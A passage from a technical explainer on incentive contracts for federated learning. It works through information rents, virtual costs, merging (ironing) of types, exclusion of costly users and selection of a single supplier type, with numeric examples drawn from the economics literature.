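$$r_2 = r_3 + c_2(d_2 - d_3) = 140 + 2 \times 23 = 186$$

$$r_1 = r_2 + c_1(d_1 - d_2) = 186 + 1 \times 42 = 228$$

A lower payment to one type also lowers the floor for the next, so no menu with these sizes can pay any type less. It makes no difference how many users of each type there are. Substituting each line into the next gives the general formula:

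$$r_j = c_j d_j + \sum_{m=j+1}^{J} (c_m - c_{m-1})\, d_m$$

The first term is the user's own cost and the sum is the information rent. The sum is $(2-1)\times 58 + (4-2)\times 35 = 128$ for type 1, $(4-2)\times 35 = 70$ for type 2, and zero for type 3. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) derives the same formula for phones that differ in both data cost and upload time.

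Here is what each type gains, in cents, from each option:

| | 100 examples for 228 | 58 examples for 186 | 35 examples for 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (1 cent each) | **128** | 128 | 105 |
| Type 2 (2 cents each) | 28 | **70** | 70 |
| Type 3 (4 cents each) | −172 | −46 | **0** |

Bold figures mark the option the server intends for each type. No type can do better by switching, though types 1 and 2 would do equally well with the next option down.

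The table also shows how rents build up. A type 1 user who takes type 2's option gets the 70 cents that type 2 users gain from it and saves another cent on each of the 58 examples, for a total of 128 cents. Type 1 users must gain at least that much from the large option. Their rent depends on how much the server buys from types 2 and 3, not on the size of their own option. Each extra example the server asks of type 3 raises the rent of each other type by 2 cents.

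The server pays a total of 554 cents for one user of each type, of which 356 cover the users' costs and 198 are rent. With a flat price, it would need to offer 4 cents per example to attract type 3, and the same 193 examples would cost 772 cents.

The ties in the table matter in practice because an indifferent type 1 user may well choose the smaller job. The server can break the ties by paying a little extra, but the extra amounts add up across types. If type 3 gets one more cent, type 2 needs two more and type 1 three more, which makes the payments 141, 188 and 231. With ten types, the lowest-cost type would get ten extra cents. Francetich and Schipper show that rounding can also prevent ties. In their model, payments are whole numbers and costs fall just below whole numbers, such as 0.99 or 1.99, so no user is indifferent between two different options.

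### Who needs persuading to join

Only type 3's participation constraint *binds*, meaning it holds with equality. Type 1 would still join if the server paid it 128 cents less, and type 2 if the server paid it 70 cents less. The server has to pay them more because they would otherwise choose other options on the menu.

If the server wanted data from type 1 alone, it could offer only one contract, 100 examples for 100 cents. Type 2 users would lose 100 cents by accepting, so they would stay out, and no one would earn a rent. Laffont and Martimort call this a shut-down contract. The server pays each type 1 user the 128-cent rent because it also wants types 2 and 3 to join.

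A joining cost that is the same for every user raises every payment by that amount. If installing an app takes 20 cents' worth of each user's time, type 3 needs 160 cents instead of 140. The gaps between payments don't change, so the others rise to 206 and 248, and every comparison between options comes out as before. An outside option worth 20 cents to every user has the same effect. Ding, Fang and Huang leave the value of waiting time out of their model to simplify it. Their users all wait for the same deadline in each round, so including that value would raise every payment by the same constant.

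Outside options are usually unequal, though. Laffont and Martimort point out that people who are more productive in a job often have better alternatives. In federated learning, an organisation with efficient hardware and well-organised records can supply data cheaply, but may also be able to train a decent model alone.

Suppose type 1 users have an alternative worth 150 cents. They gain only 128 from the menu, so they leave. To keep them, the server must pay at least 250 cents, which covers their cost of 100 and matches the alternative. At that payment, type 2 users would gain 50 cents from the large option, less than the 70 they gain from their own, and type 3 users would lose 150. Type 1 users gain 150 from their own option and at most 128 from the others. Each type still prefers its own option, so the other two payments can stay the same.

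Under the third condition, if type 2's payment is 186 cents, type 1's can be anything from 228 to 270 cents. An outside option worth up to 128 cents therefore costs the server nothing extra, and one worth between 128 and 170 cents raises only type 1's payment.

In that middle range the server also has less reason to keep type 2's size small. It must leave type 1 users a gain of 150 cents in any case, and they would switch to type 2's option only if it gave them more. So the server can raise type 2's size from 58 to 71, the size it would choose if it could see costs. Type 2's payment becomes 212 cents, and a type 1 user who took that option would gain only 141. The server pays 26 cents more, and its noise loss falls by about 32.

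### When costly users pretend to be cheap

Suppose type 1's alternative is worth 200 cents, so the server has to pay 300 for 100 examples. Type 2 users would now gain 100 cents from that option, more than the 70 from their own, so they would pose as type 1. This reverses the usual problem, in which low-cost users pose as high-cost ones. The server could pay type 2 users 30 cents more. Or it could ask type 1 users for 130 examples and pay 330, which still leaves them 200 cents but would leave type 2 users only 70. Either change adds 30 cents to one type's payment, but the second also gets the server 30 more examples.

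Lewis and Sappington coined the term "countervailing incentives" for this in 1989. They studied regulated firms in which those with low marginal costs have high fixed costs, which has the same effect as a good outside option. A data supplier could easily be in this position, for example if it runs an expensive record system that makes each extra record cheap to process.

Laffont and Martimort work out the best contract for two types as the cheap type's alternative improves. Applied to costs of 1 and 2 cents, a value weight of 10,000 and twice as many type 1 users as type 2 users, their solution gives:

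| Type 1's alternative is worth | Type 1's size | Type 2's size | Who gains more than the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50 | 100 | 50 | Type 1 |
| 50 to 71 | 100 | Same number as the alternative | Nobody |
| 71 to 100 | 100 | 71 | Nobody |
| 100 to 141 | Same number as the alternative | 71 | Nobody |
| More than 141 | 141 | 71 | Type 2 |

In the middle row, the server buys the same amounts as it would if it knew everyone's costs, and private information costs it nothing. When the alternative is worth less than the range in that row, the server buys too little from type 2 users to avoid overpaying type 1 users. When it is worth more, the server buys too much from type 1 users to discourage type 2 users from taking the type 1 contract. In the last row, even this doesn't discourage them enough. If the alternative is worth 200 cents, the server pays type 1 users 341 cents for 141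 examples and must pay type 2 users 59 cents more than their cost.

With three or more types, payments that make the extreme types join can still fail to attract users in the middle. *Screening with Product Mismatch* observes that participation no longer depends on a single extreme type.

*Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) is about buyers who each have a different ideal product, but the same difficulty arises when users have different alternatives. If the three earlier types, with sizes of 100, 58 and 35, have alternatives worth 150, 130 and 0 cents, the cheapest payments are 288, 246 and 154 cents. Type 1 users gain 38 cents more than their alternative is worth and type 3 users gain 14, but type 2 users gain nothing, because types 1 and 3 are both tempted by the type 2 option. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, establishes the general result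 that rents need not fall steadily as costs rise, and that types in the middle may earn no rent or drop out altogether.

When the option meant for a middle type attracts both neighbouring types, the server wants to buy less data from the middle type to deter the cheaper users and more to deter the costlier ones. Lewis and Sappington found that the best contract gives a range of middle types the same option. According to Laffont and Martimort, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare later traced this result to an assumption about how fixed costs vary across types, and showed that under the opposite assumption each type can have its own option.

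Sometimes the server should let users with good alternatives leave. Laffont and Martimort describe a study of electricity customers who could bypass the network by building their own supply. A moderately efficient network kept its largest customers by offering them better terms, while an inefficient one was better off losing them.

### Before and after users learn their costs

So far, users know their costs when they sign. Suppose instead that they sign before learning their costs, and that each is equally likely to be type 1, 2 or 3. They will join if they expect to break even, so a gain as one type can offset a loss as another. Their average gain from the original menu is (128 + 70 + 0)/3 = 66 cents. The server can therefore cut every payment by 66, to 162, 120 and 74. The gaps between payments stay the same, so users still choose the option meant for their type, and the server pays no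 rent on average. It can then also buy the sizes it would choose if it could see costs.

Users who turn out to be type 3 lose 66 cents and will want to quit as soon as they find out, so the server needs a contract that holds them to the deal. If users can quit, each type must break even after learning its cost, and the payments return to 228, 186 and 140. Cautious users also want compensation for the chance of a loss. Laffont and Martimort show that the more users dislike risk, the closer the best contract comes to the one for users who already know their costs.

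Users in federated learning are somewhere in between, because they can only estimate the privacy part of their cost when they join. Suppose that type 3's marginal cost of 4 cents is an average, and the actual cost turns out to be 3 cents for half of these users and 5 cents for the other half. All of them agree to contribute 35 examples for 140 cents, but those with the higher cost lose 35 cents and may ask to withdraw their data after training.

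The server may also want to change the deal. Once a type 3 user has chosen 35 examples, the server would gain by buying 15 more at 4 cents each, because its noise loss would fall by 86 cents and it would pay 60. The user would not object. But if type 1 users expected this follow-up offer, they would pose as type 3 and gain 105 cents from the small option and 45 from the extra examples, for a total of 150 instead of 128. Laffont and Martimort note that the problem disappears if the relationship ends once users have made their choice. A server that returns to the same users for every new model doesn't have that protection.

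## Choose data sizes when costs are private

The payment rule gives the lowest payments for any data sizes that don't rise with cost, but the server still has to choose the sizes. If it knew every user's cost, it would use the square-root rule and ask types 1, 2 and 3 for 100, 71 and 50 examples. When costs are private, it can use the same rule but must replace each type's marginal cost with its *virtual cost*, which also counts the rent that lower-cost users gain from that type's option. In the running example, the sizes become 100, 58 and 35.

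### What one more example costs the server

Suppose there is one user of each type, with costs of 1, 2 and 4 cents per example. If the server asks the type 3 user for one more example, it must pay that user 4 cents more and raise the rents of the two lower-cost users by 2 cents each. The server therefore pays 8 cents in total for an example that costs the user 4 cents to provide.

For the general case, let $I_j$ be the number of type $j$ users and $N_j$ the number of users of type $j$ or any cheaper type. The server wants to minimise noise loss plus payments:

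$$\sum_j I_j\left(\frac{a_j}{d_j} + r_j\right)$$

Each example in type $j$'s option adds $c_j - c_{j-1}$ to the rent of every cheaper user, and there are $N_{j-1}$ of them. Substituting the payments and collecting everything that multiplies $d_j$ gives

$$\sum_j I_j\left(\frac{a_j}{d_j} + v_j\,d_j\right), \qquad v_j = c_j + (c_j - c_{j-1})\,\frac{N_{j-1}}{I_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the virtual cost. For type 1 it equals the marginal cost, because $N_0$ is zero. The payments have dropped out, and each size now appears in a term of its own, just as it did when the server knew the costs. The best size for each type is therefore

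$$d_j = \sqrt{\frac{a_j}{v_j}}$$

as long as these sizes don't rise with cost.

Ding and colleagues reach the same result in a different notation. They write the size as $\sqrt{A_j/B_j}$, which for users who cannot leave after training has

$$A_j = \frac{\varrho I_j}{T}, \qquad B_j = \gamma\left(c_j N_j - c_{j-1} N_{j-1}\right)$$

where $\varrho$ converts sampling noise into lost accuracy, $T$ is the number of training rounds and $\gamma$ is the weight the server puts on money. The bracket equals $I_j v_j$, so the two formulas agree when $a = \varrho/(\gamma T)$. If users can leave, $A_j$ and $B_j$ gain extra terms but the square root stays.

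Their bracket makes sense if we think of the server as buying examples in layers. The payments of 228, 186 and 140 cents are equivalent to paying 4 cents per example for the first 35 from each of the three users, 2 cents for the next 23 from each of types 1 and 2, and 1 cent for the last 42 from type 1. If type 3's size goes up by one, the server buys one more example from each of three users in the first layer, which costs 12 cents, and one fewer from each of two users in the second, which saves 4 cents. The difference of 8 cents is the virtual cost.

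### The running example

With a value weight of 10,000 and one user of each type, the formula gives:

| Type | Marginal cost | Virtual cost | Size if costs are known | Size if costs are private | Server's total if known | Server's total if private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 70.7 | 57.7 | 283 | 346 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 50 | 35.4 | 400 | 566 |
| Sum | | | | | 883 | 1,112 |

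The last column assigns each rent to the option that causes it, not to the user who receives it. Because costs are private, the server's total is 229 cents higher. Rents account for 199 cents of the increase, and the other 30 come from buying less data than would otherwise be worthwhile.

The server accepts that loss of 30 because it saves more in rent. If it kept the sizes of 100, 71 and 50, it would pay rents of 271 cents, and its total would be 1,154. If it takes one example away from type 3, starting from 50, the noise loss rises by 4.08 cents and the payment for the user's own work falls by 4, so the server loses less than a tenth of a cent. But the rents of the two cheaper users fall by 4 cents in total. Each further example removed adds more to the noise loss. The server stops at about 35, where removing another example would add 8 cents to the noise loss, as much as it would save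 in payment and rents.

Type 1's size stays at 100 because no cheaper user could profit by taking that option. Laffont and Martimort show that this holds for any number of types: the server buys the same amount from the cheapest type as it would if it knew the costs, and less from all the others. Type 3's size falls the most here, by 29% compared with 18% for type 2, because two users are cheaper than type 3 and the cost gap between types 2 and 3 is wider than the gap between types 1 and 2.

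The type with the highest cost doesn't always have its data size cut by the largest percentage, though. If the costs were 1, 4 and 5.5 cents, type 2's size would fall by 24% and type 3's by 20%, because the largest jump in cost would be between types 1 and 2.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of the noise loss, so a server whose loss falls more slowly than $a/d$ can use its own formula for data size, with $v_j$ in place of the cost. For example, if the loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and type 1 supplies 100 examples, types 2 and 3 would supply 48 and 25.

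### How the mix of users changes the menu

A type's virtual cost depends on the ratio of cheaper users to users of that type. If cheap users are common, an extra example from a rare, costly user raises the rents paid to many cheaper users. The next table keeps the costs at 1, 2 and 4 cents and changes only the mix of users. Its last column shows what the server would spend if it offered every user 200 cents for 50 examples, the best single offer that all three types will accept.

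| Users of types 1, 2 and 3 | Virtual costs | Sizes | Total, costs known | Total, menu | Total, single offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 8 | 100, 58, 35 | 883 | 1,112 | 1,200 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1, 10, 22 | 100, 32, 21 | 2,283 | 3,171 | 4,000 |
| 1, 1, 8 | 1, 3, 4.5 | 100, 58, 47 | 3,683 | 3,941 | 4,000 |

A single offer costs 26% more than the menu when most users have low costs, but only 1.5% more when most have high costs, so a designer could reasonably skip the menu in the second case. Ding and colleagues' simulation, which has five equal groups of users, is closer to that case. With the costs they simulate, a single offer to users who cannot leave would cost the server about 4% more than the best menu.

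The server needs to know the mix of types to find the best sizes, but a wrong estimate does fairly little harm. Suppose it believes that the types are equally common when eight users in ten are type 1. It publishes sizes of 100, 58 and 35 instead of 100, 32 and 21, and its total is 8% higher than it could have been. Every user still joins and picks the option meant for their type, because the payments depend on the costs and the sizes but not on the mix. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) makes the same point about a seller of one object who doesn't know how much each bidder would pay. If the seller's estimates of the probabilities are wrong, bidders will still take part and bid honestly, but the seller may earn less.

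These cuts in data size also assume that users do the work they sign up for. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts Under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a seller whose marginal cost is private, whose effort nobody can verify, and on whom the buyer cannot impose large penalties. They find that the best contract cuts quantities less than it would if only the cost were private, and that it may give sellers with the highest costs the same option. A server that also has to motivate careful labelling, for instance, should probably cut data sizes less than the virtual cost implies.

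### Higher costs can mean higher rents

If every marginal cost is four times as high, every virtual cost is too, and every size falls by half, to 50, 29 and 18. Rents double because the gaps between the costs are four times as wide and the sizes are half as large. Type 1's gain rises from 128 to 257 cents and type 2's from 71 to 141. The server's total doubles to 2,224.

Ding and colleagues used a simulation to compare a contract that lets users withdraw their data with one that doesn't, where users' privacy costs are higher. As they raised the costs of users who cannot withdraw, users as a whole became more likely to be better off than under the contract that allows withdrawal, and the server became more likely to be worse off. They call this result counter-intuitive. They explain that because users have private information, the server pays them more than their costs, and the excess grows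 with the costs.

That is true when costs grow in proportion, but not for every rise in costs. Suppose each example costs every user 4 cents more, say because a new law requires a consent form for each one. The marginal costs become 5, 6 and 8 cents. The gaps between them stay the same and the data sizes fall to 45, 38 and 29, so type 1's rent drops from 128 to 96 cents and type 2's from 71 to 58. Rents depend on the differences between users' costs, so a change that makes users more alike, such as a training app that runs efficiently on old phones, would tend to reduce rents even if it saved everyone money. A user whose costs alone rise doesn't gain either, because that user then belongs to a type with a lower rent.

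### When the sizes come out in the wrong order

The formula treats each type separately, so it can assign more data to a costly type than to a cheaper one. Suppose type 3 users hold rare data, so the server gives their updates double weight in the average. This quadruples their value weight from 10,000 to 40,000, and the formula now gives data sizes of 100, 57.7 and 70.7 for types 1, 2 and 3.

Not all users would choose the option meant for their type. The formula pays types 1, 2 and 3 299, 257 and 283 cents respectively. Type 3 users would break even on their own option and gain 26 cents from type 2's, so they would choose the smaller job. Type 1 users would gain 199 cents from their own option and 212 from type 3's, so they would choose the 71-example option over the 100-example one. Changing the payments wouldn't help, because no payments can get users with higher costs to supply more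 data than users with lower costs.

The best the server can do is to give types 2 and 3 the same option. They become *merged types*. Together they have a value weight of 10,000 + 40,000 and a virtual cost of 3 + 8, so the shared size is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{50{,}000}{11}} = 67.4$$

The server pays 270 cents, type 3's cost, for this option and 302 cents for type 1's 100 examples. Type 1 gains 202 cents from either option, type 2 gains 135 and type 3 breaks even. The server's total is 1,683 cents. The three separate sizes would have given 1,678 if users had chosen them as intended, so merging costs the server very little.

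Types 2 and 3 must get the same size. The users' choices rule out asking type 2 for less data than type 3, and asking it for more would waste money. Type 2's best size is smaller than type 3's, so if type 2 were asked for more, either its size would be above its best or type 3's would be below its best. The server could save money by moving that size towards its best, and could keep doing so until the two sizes were equal.

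### Merging without rare data

Types can also merge when the server values everyone's data equally. The numbers in Ding and colleagues' simulation cause it, if users cannot leave. Their five groups are the same size and have a value weight of 100 million each:

| Marginal cost | Virtual cost | Size if cost is known | Separate size | Size after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 3,300 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
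| 5,800 | 8,300 | 131 | 110 | 114 |
| 6,200 | 7,000 | 127 | 120 | 114 |
| 7,200 | 10,200 | 118 | 99 | 99 |
| 9,700 | 19,700 | 102 | 71 | 71 |

The group with a cost of 5,800 has a higher virtual cost than the group with a cost of 6,200. Each example from the 5,800 group raises the rent of every user in the cheapest group by 2,500, the gap between 3,300 and 5,800. Each example from the 6,200 group raises the rent of each cheaper user by only 400. When two groups have nearly equal costs and a wide gap separates them from the next cheaper group, they will often merge, and a designer loses little by treating them as one type from the start.

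A rare middle type can have the same effect. In Laffont and Martimort's example with three equally spaced costs and equal value weights, types 2 and 3 merge when type 2's share of all users is smaller than the product of the other two shares. If types 1 and 3 are equally common, this happens when type 2 makes up less than about 17% of users. Many type 1 users would then collect rent on type 2's option, while few type 2 users would supply data in return.

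Economists often rule out merging by assuming that the ratio of lower-cost users to users of a given type rises from one type to the next. Laffont and Martimort call this the monotone hazard rate property. This assumption is enough to prevent merging only if the costs are evenly spaced or the gaps between them widen. In the simulation above, the ratio rises through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but two groups still merge.

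### The merging algorithm

With $J$ types there are $2^{J-1}$ ways to merge neighbours, since each boundary between two types either stays or goes. That makes 16 ways for five types and 512 for ten. The server doesn't need to try them all:

1. For each type, compute $A_j = I_j a_j$ and $B_j = c_j N_j - c_{j-1} N_{j-1}$.
2. Go through the types from the cheapest up, starting each one as a group of its own.
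3. If the newest group has a higher ratio $A/B$ than the group before it, combine the two by adding their $A$s and their $B$s. Compare the combined group with the one before it, and keep combining until the ratios fall from group to group.
4. Give every type in a group the size $\sqrt{\sum A / \sum B}$, and then work out the payments.

In the example with rare data, the ratios for types 1, 2 and 3 are 10,000, 3,333 and 5,000. Type 3's ratio is higher than type 2's, so the two types combine into a group with a ratio of 50,000/11, or about 4,545. This is below 10,000, so type 1 stays separate. Each combination reduces the number of groups by one, so there are at most $J - 1$ combinations, and the work grows in proportion to the number of types. Statisticians call this procedure "pool adjacent violators" and use it to fit a curve that must not change direction.

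Ding and colleagues prove that the best sizes are unique and give an algorithm that also runs in linear time. The printed version is flawed because it splits the leading types off from a group as soon as their combined ratio is at least as high as the whole group's, without checking them against the types that come next. Take four types with equal $B$ and ratios of 5,500, 8,000, 1,000 and 6,000. The printed steps give sizes of 74, 89, 59 and 59, so the cheapest type supplies less than the second cheapest and the menu fails. The correct sizes are 82, 82, 59 and 59. The flaw doesn't affect the theorem, and the printed steps give the right answer for the five groups in the simulation, but anyone who writes code for a menu should use the procedure above.

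Economists call this kind of merging *ironing*, a technique from Myerson's work on auctions. Myerson replaces each bidder's private value with a lower figure, the counterpart of a virtual cost, and sells to the bidder with the highest figure. This fails if the figure sometimes falls as the value rises, because bidders would then gain by understating what they would pay. To fix this, Myerson adds up the figures across the range of possible values, plots the running total, and draws the highest convex curve that lies on or below it. The slope of this second curve sets each bidder's priority. Wherever the two curves differ, the second is a straight line, so all bidders in that stretch get the same priority.

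The same picture works for a data menu, with the running total of $A$ plotted against the running total of $B$. In the example with rare data, the points after the origin are (1, 10,000), (4, 20,000) and (12, 60,000). The slope of each segment is that type's ratio, and the slopes have to fall from left to right. The middle point lies in a dip, so a string stretched tightly over the points would skip it and run straight from (1, 10,000) to (12, 60,000) with a slope of 4,545, the ratio of the merged group. The string goes over the points here instead of under them because data sizes must fall with cost, while a bidder's priority must rise with value.

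### Leaving the costliest users out

With an $a/d$ loss, the server buys some data from every user. Suppose instead that a user who contributes nothing costs the server a fixed 500 cents, because it can fall back on a generic model for that user. Serving a type with value weight $a$ costs $2\sqrt{a v}$ cents per user. For type 3, this is 400 cents if the server knows users' costs, so it would serve that type. With private costs it is 566 cents, so the server excludes type 3.

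The menu shrinks to two options: 100 examples for 158 cents, or 58 examples for 115 cents plus the fraction of a cent that type 2 needs to break even. Type 1's rent falls from 128 to 58 cents, and type 2's falls to zero. The server's total drops from 1,112 to 1,046, even though the new total includes 500 for the missing user.

Laffont and Martimort weigh the benefit of trading with a costly type against the rent that the trade causes. Type 3's 35 examples cost 141 cents to supply and leave a noise loss of 283 cents. The total of 424 cents is 76 cents less than the 500-cent loss without them, so the trade would create value. But it would also raise the other users' rents by another 141 cents, which is more than the gain, so the server turns it down.

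The seller in Myerson's auctions refuses in the same way. Suppose a single bidder's value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. Any sale would create value, but if the seller accepted any offer, the bidder would always claim to value the object at almost nothing. The seller earns the most on average by refusing anything below 50. Half the time there is no sale, and the average revenue is 25.

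Finding the cut-off takes no extra work. A type's virtual cost depends only on cheaper users, so as the merging algorithm works up from the cheapest type, it produces the best menu for the types covered so far. The server adds 500 cents to each menu's cost for every user left out and picks the menu with the lowest total. With one user of each type, the totals are 1,200 for serving type 1 alone, 1,046 for types 1 and 2, and 1,112 for all three. If eight users in ten are type 1, serving type 2 costs 632 cents per user, which is more than 500, so the server drops that type as well. The model would then be trained only on data from the people who find it easiest to contribute, so the 500 should include whatever the server would lose if the model worked badly for everyone else.

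The answer also depends on whether a user's data replace the generic model or are combined with it. The calculation above assumes that they replace it, so a few examples are worth nothing until there are enough to beat it. Perhaps the server could combine the two. Suppose that the generic model is worth 20 examples of the user's own data, so that the loss is $a/(d + 20)$, which again equals 500 when $d$ is zero. The best size is then 20 examples below the usual one. Type 3 supplies 15 examples, and serving that type costs 406 cents, less than 500, so the server keeps it on the menu. With this loss, a type drops out only when its virtual cost exceeds 25 cents, compared with 6.25 cents when the data replace the generic model.

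A fixed cost of joining has the opposite effect. Laffont and Martimort show that if the first unit is valuable enough and joining is free, the buyer accepts every type. If users need compensation for joining or have a good alternative, the buyer can do better by turning away the highest-cost type when low-cost types are common enough. A server that has to install software or sign a legal agreement with every contributor should therefore check the cut-off even if its loss formula suggests that everyone is worth including.

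The server excludes the most users when one user's data can substitute for another's. In *Contract Design for Adaptive Federated Learning*, Yang, Cui and Cheung use the same rent term as above in the server's payments, but their users sell rounds of training instead of examples, and all users' work adds up to one total. They prove that the server should recruit only the type with the highest contribution for its cost, and that it then loses nothing by not knowing users' costs. The recruited type has the lowest marginal cost, so its virtual cost equals its real one.

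## Contract for data that are pooled across users

The single-type result of Yang and colleagues also holds when users sell examples instead of rounds of training, as long as only the total amount of data matters. This is the case if users hold similar data and the server weights each update by the number of examples used to compute it, because an example then improves the model equally no matter which user it comes from.

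### Why one type supplies everything

Suppose there is one user of each type, with marginal costs of 1, 2 and 4 cents per example. The server's loss is $A/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the total number of examples and $A$ is 2,000 cents, so 100 examples leave a loss of 200 cents whoever supplies them. If the three users supply equal shares, their total cost is about 233 cents. Moving one example from the type 3 user to the type 1 user saves 3 cents and leaves the loss unchanged. The server should therefore have the type 1 user supply all 100 examples, for 100 cents.

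Splitting the examples equally is even less attractive when costs are private. Every type would get the same offer, which must cover type 3's cost, so the server would pay 4 cents for every example, or 400 cents in all. If the server instead offers 100 cents for 100 examples, only type 1 accepts, and it earns no rent because the server no longer needs to buy data from the costlier types.

For the same reason, the buyer in the auction by Hu and colleagues takes every sample from the seller whose information is cheapest.

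The argument assumes that users never run out of data and that each user's cost per example is constant. The server must pay rents again when cheap data run short. If the type 1 user has only 40 examples, a server that knew everyone's costs would buy another 23 from type 2, for a total of 338 cents in loss and payments. When costs are private, each type 2 example also adds a cent to type 1's rent, so the server buys only 8 and its total is 353 cents.

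### The two-thirds rule

To find how much to buy from the chosen type, the server minimises the loss plus the payment, $A/\sqrt{D} + cD$. One more example reduces the loss by about $A/(2D^{3/2})$ and adds $c$ to the payment. Setting these equal gives

$$D = \left(\frac{A}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

which is the general exponent formula with $\rho = 1/2$. With $A = 2{,}000$, the server gets:

| Marginal cost of the chosen type | Total data | Loss | Payment | Server's total |
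|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 63 | 252 | 126 | 378 |
| 4 | 40 | 317 | 159 | 476 |
| 8 | 25 | 400 | 200 | 600 |

If the cost per example is eight times as high, the server buys a quarter of the data, and the sum of its loss and payment doubles. The loss is always twice the payment. The rule fixes only the total number of examples, so ten type 1 users could each supply 10 examples for 10 cents.

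As with separate losses, moderate mistakes in the data size add little to the total, but a server that underestimates the cost of its only suppliers gets no data.

### Ranking users by time and cost together

The two-thirds rule comes from the contract by Ding, Fang and Huang, whose users differ in communication time as well as cost. In each round, every participating user computes one update and sends it to the server, which waits until a deadline. The total training time $T$ is fixed, so a later deadline means fewer rounds. If the server sets the deadline at $t$ and buys from users with marginal cost $c$, its total is

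$$\gamma_1\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} + \frac{t}{T}\right) + \gamma_2\, c\, D$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the weight on accuracy and $\gamma_2$ is the weight on money. $D$ counts examples over all rounds, so an example that a user trains on in ten rounds is counted and paid for ten times. The bracketed expression is a known bound on the error of this kind of training, with constants omitted. Its first term is sampling noise, and its second is the error that remains because training stops after a limited number of rounds.

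For any deadline, the server should buy only from the cheapest type that can meet it. Inserting the best $D$ for that type turns the total into an index:

$$G(c,t) = \frac{\gamma_1}{T}\,t \;+\; 1.89\,\gamma_1^{2/3}\gamma_2^{1/3}\,c^{1/3}$$

The server picks the type with the lowest $G$, which combines a type's two private traits, time and cost, into the server's total if it buys from that type alone. Time enters $G$ directly, but cost enters only through its cube root, because the server buys less when the cost is high.

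In the simulation by Ding, Fang and Huang, $T$ is 10, $\gamma_1$ is about 6,751 and $\gamma_2$ is 1. With these numbers both parts of the index have a weight of about 675, so the ranking depends simply on the time plus the cube root of the cost:

| Type | Communication time | Marginal cost | Time plus cube root of cost | Server's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 2,768 |
| B | 4.0 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 4,118 |
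| C | 1.3 | 357.9 | 8.4 | 5,671 |
| D | 7.5 | 46.7 | 11.1 | 7,494 |
| E | 8.5 | 175.6 | 14.1 | 9,519 |

Type A ranks first, although B is cheaper and C is faster. D and E cannot rank first, whatever weight the server puts on time, because B is both cheaper and faster than they are. With more time to train, the number of rounds matters less, and B overtakes A once $T$ exceeds about 50.

The server should choose only one type even if two tie. Suppose type B needed only 2.0 units of time, which would give it the same index as A. If the server hired both, it would wait for B in every round and still pay A's higher cost for some of the examples.

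*Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) handles users with several traits differently. It assumes that one number sums up each user's hardware and availability, rather than deriving that number from the training process. It also values each type's work separately and adds up the values, so the data aren't pooled.

Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OursFed*, object that combining private traits in a weighted sum loses information and requires someone to tune the weights. This objection largely does not apply to the index $G$, because its weights follow from the server's goals. Xin and colleagues instead keep two traits as a pair, a user's marginal cost $c$ and a score $f$ for how fairly the model treats different groups of people in that user's data. But in their contract, a user who supplies $z$ examples for a reward $r$ gains $f r - c z$. Users with the same ratio $c/f$ therefore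 rank every option the same way, so their choices still depend on a single number.

### Three levels of information

If the server can recognise each user's type, it offers type A users exactly their cost and the others nothing. With the numbers above, it buys about 33 examples over the course of training. If there are 25 users, five of them type A, that is about one example per user per round, so the units are arbitrary.

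Suppose instead that the server knows how many users of each type there are but not who they are. Ding, Fang and Huang prove that the best contract and the server's total stay the same. The server publishes type A's deadline and pays 17.6 per example. A user could profit from this offer only by having a lower cost and still meeting the deadline, but the server would have chosen such a type instead of A because its index would be lower. Every other type is therefore too slow, too expensive or both, so no user can collect a rent.

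This works partly because a slow user can't pretend to be fast. The server sees when updates arrive and pays nothing for late ones.

Data quality is harder to check. In the contract by Yang and colleagues, users differ in cost and in how much their training improves the model, but their gain depends only on cost and payment. A low-cost user with poor data breaks even on the option meant for low-cost users with good data. If the server raised the payment slightly to make sure that users with good data joined, those with poor data would join too. The result also depends on the users with the best data having the lowest costs. If good data cost more to provide, low-cost users with poor data would take the option meant for users with good data and make a profit.

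In the third case, the server knows only the total number of users and the probability that a user belongs to each type, so the type it chooses may be absent. If each of ten users has a 20% chance of being type A, the chance that none of them is type A is 11%. In the simulation, a server with no data has a loss of about 41,900, about fifteen times its total when it buys from type A.

Ding, Fang and Huang couldn't derive a formula for the best menu in this case, so they propose a simpler contract that offers one option to a group of types and nothing to the rest. The deadline must suit the slowest type in the group, and the payment must cover the costs of the costliest. With ten users, their formulas give an expected total of about 7,070 if the server targets type A alone and 4,760 if it targets A and B. Type B users get 17.6 for examples that cost them 9.3, so private information now costs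 the server money. With 25 users, the chance of finding no type A user falls to 0.4%, and targeting type A alone is better again.

The best group can leave out a type that ranks well on its own. With three users in the simulation, the server offers its option to A, B, D and E, although C ranks above both D and E. The sum of the slowest time and the highest cube root of cost is 8.5 + 5.6 = 14.1 for this group, compared with 7.5 + 7.1 = 14.6 for A, B, C and D. The chance that no user belongs to the group is the same for both, so the group with the lower sum is better. E is slow, but including C instead would mean paying everyone C's very high cost.

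Ding, Fang and Huang report that the simple contract performs almost as well as the best possible menu in their simulation, especially with many users. They also prove that as the number of users grows without limit, the server goes back to a single type and loses nothing from its lack of information.

If type A users expected a more generous second offer when nobody accepted the first, they would wait for it, which is the usual drawback of follow-up offers.

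A buyer who knows only the probabilities also pays more in a data market. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), the buyer's best budget again depends on a single seller, but the formula contains that seller's virtual cost instead of the marginal cost.

### How large the savings are

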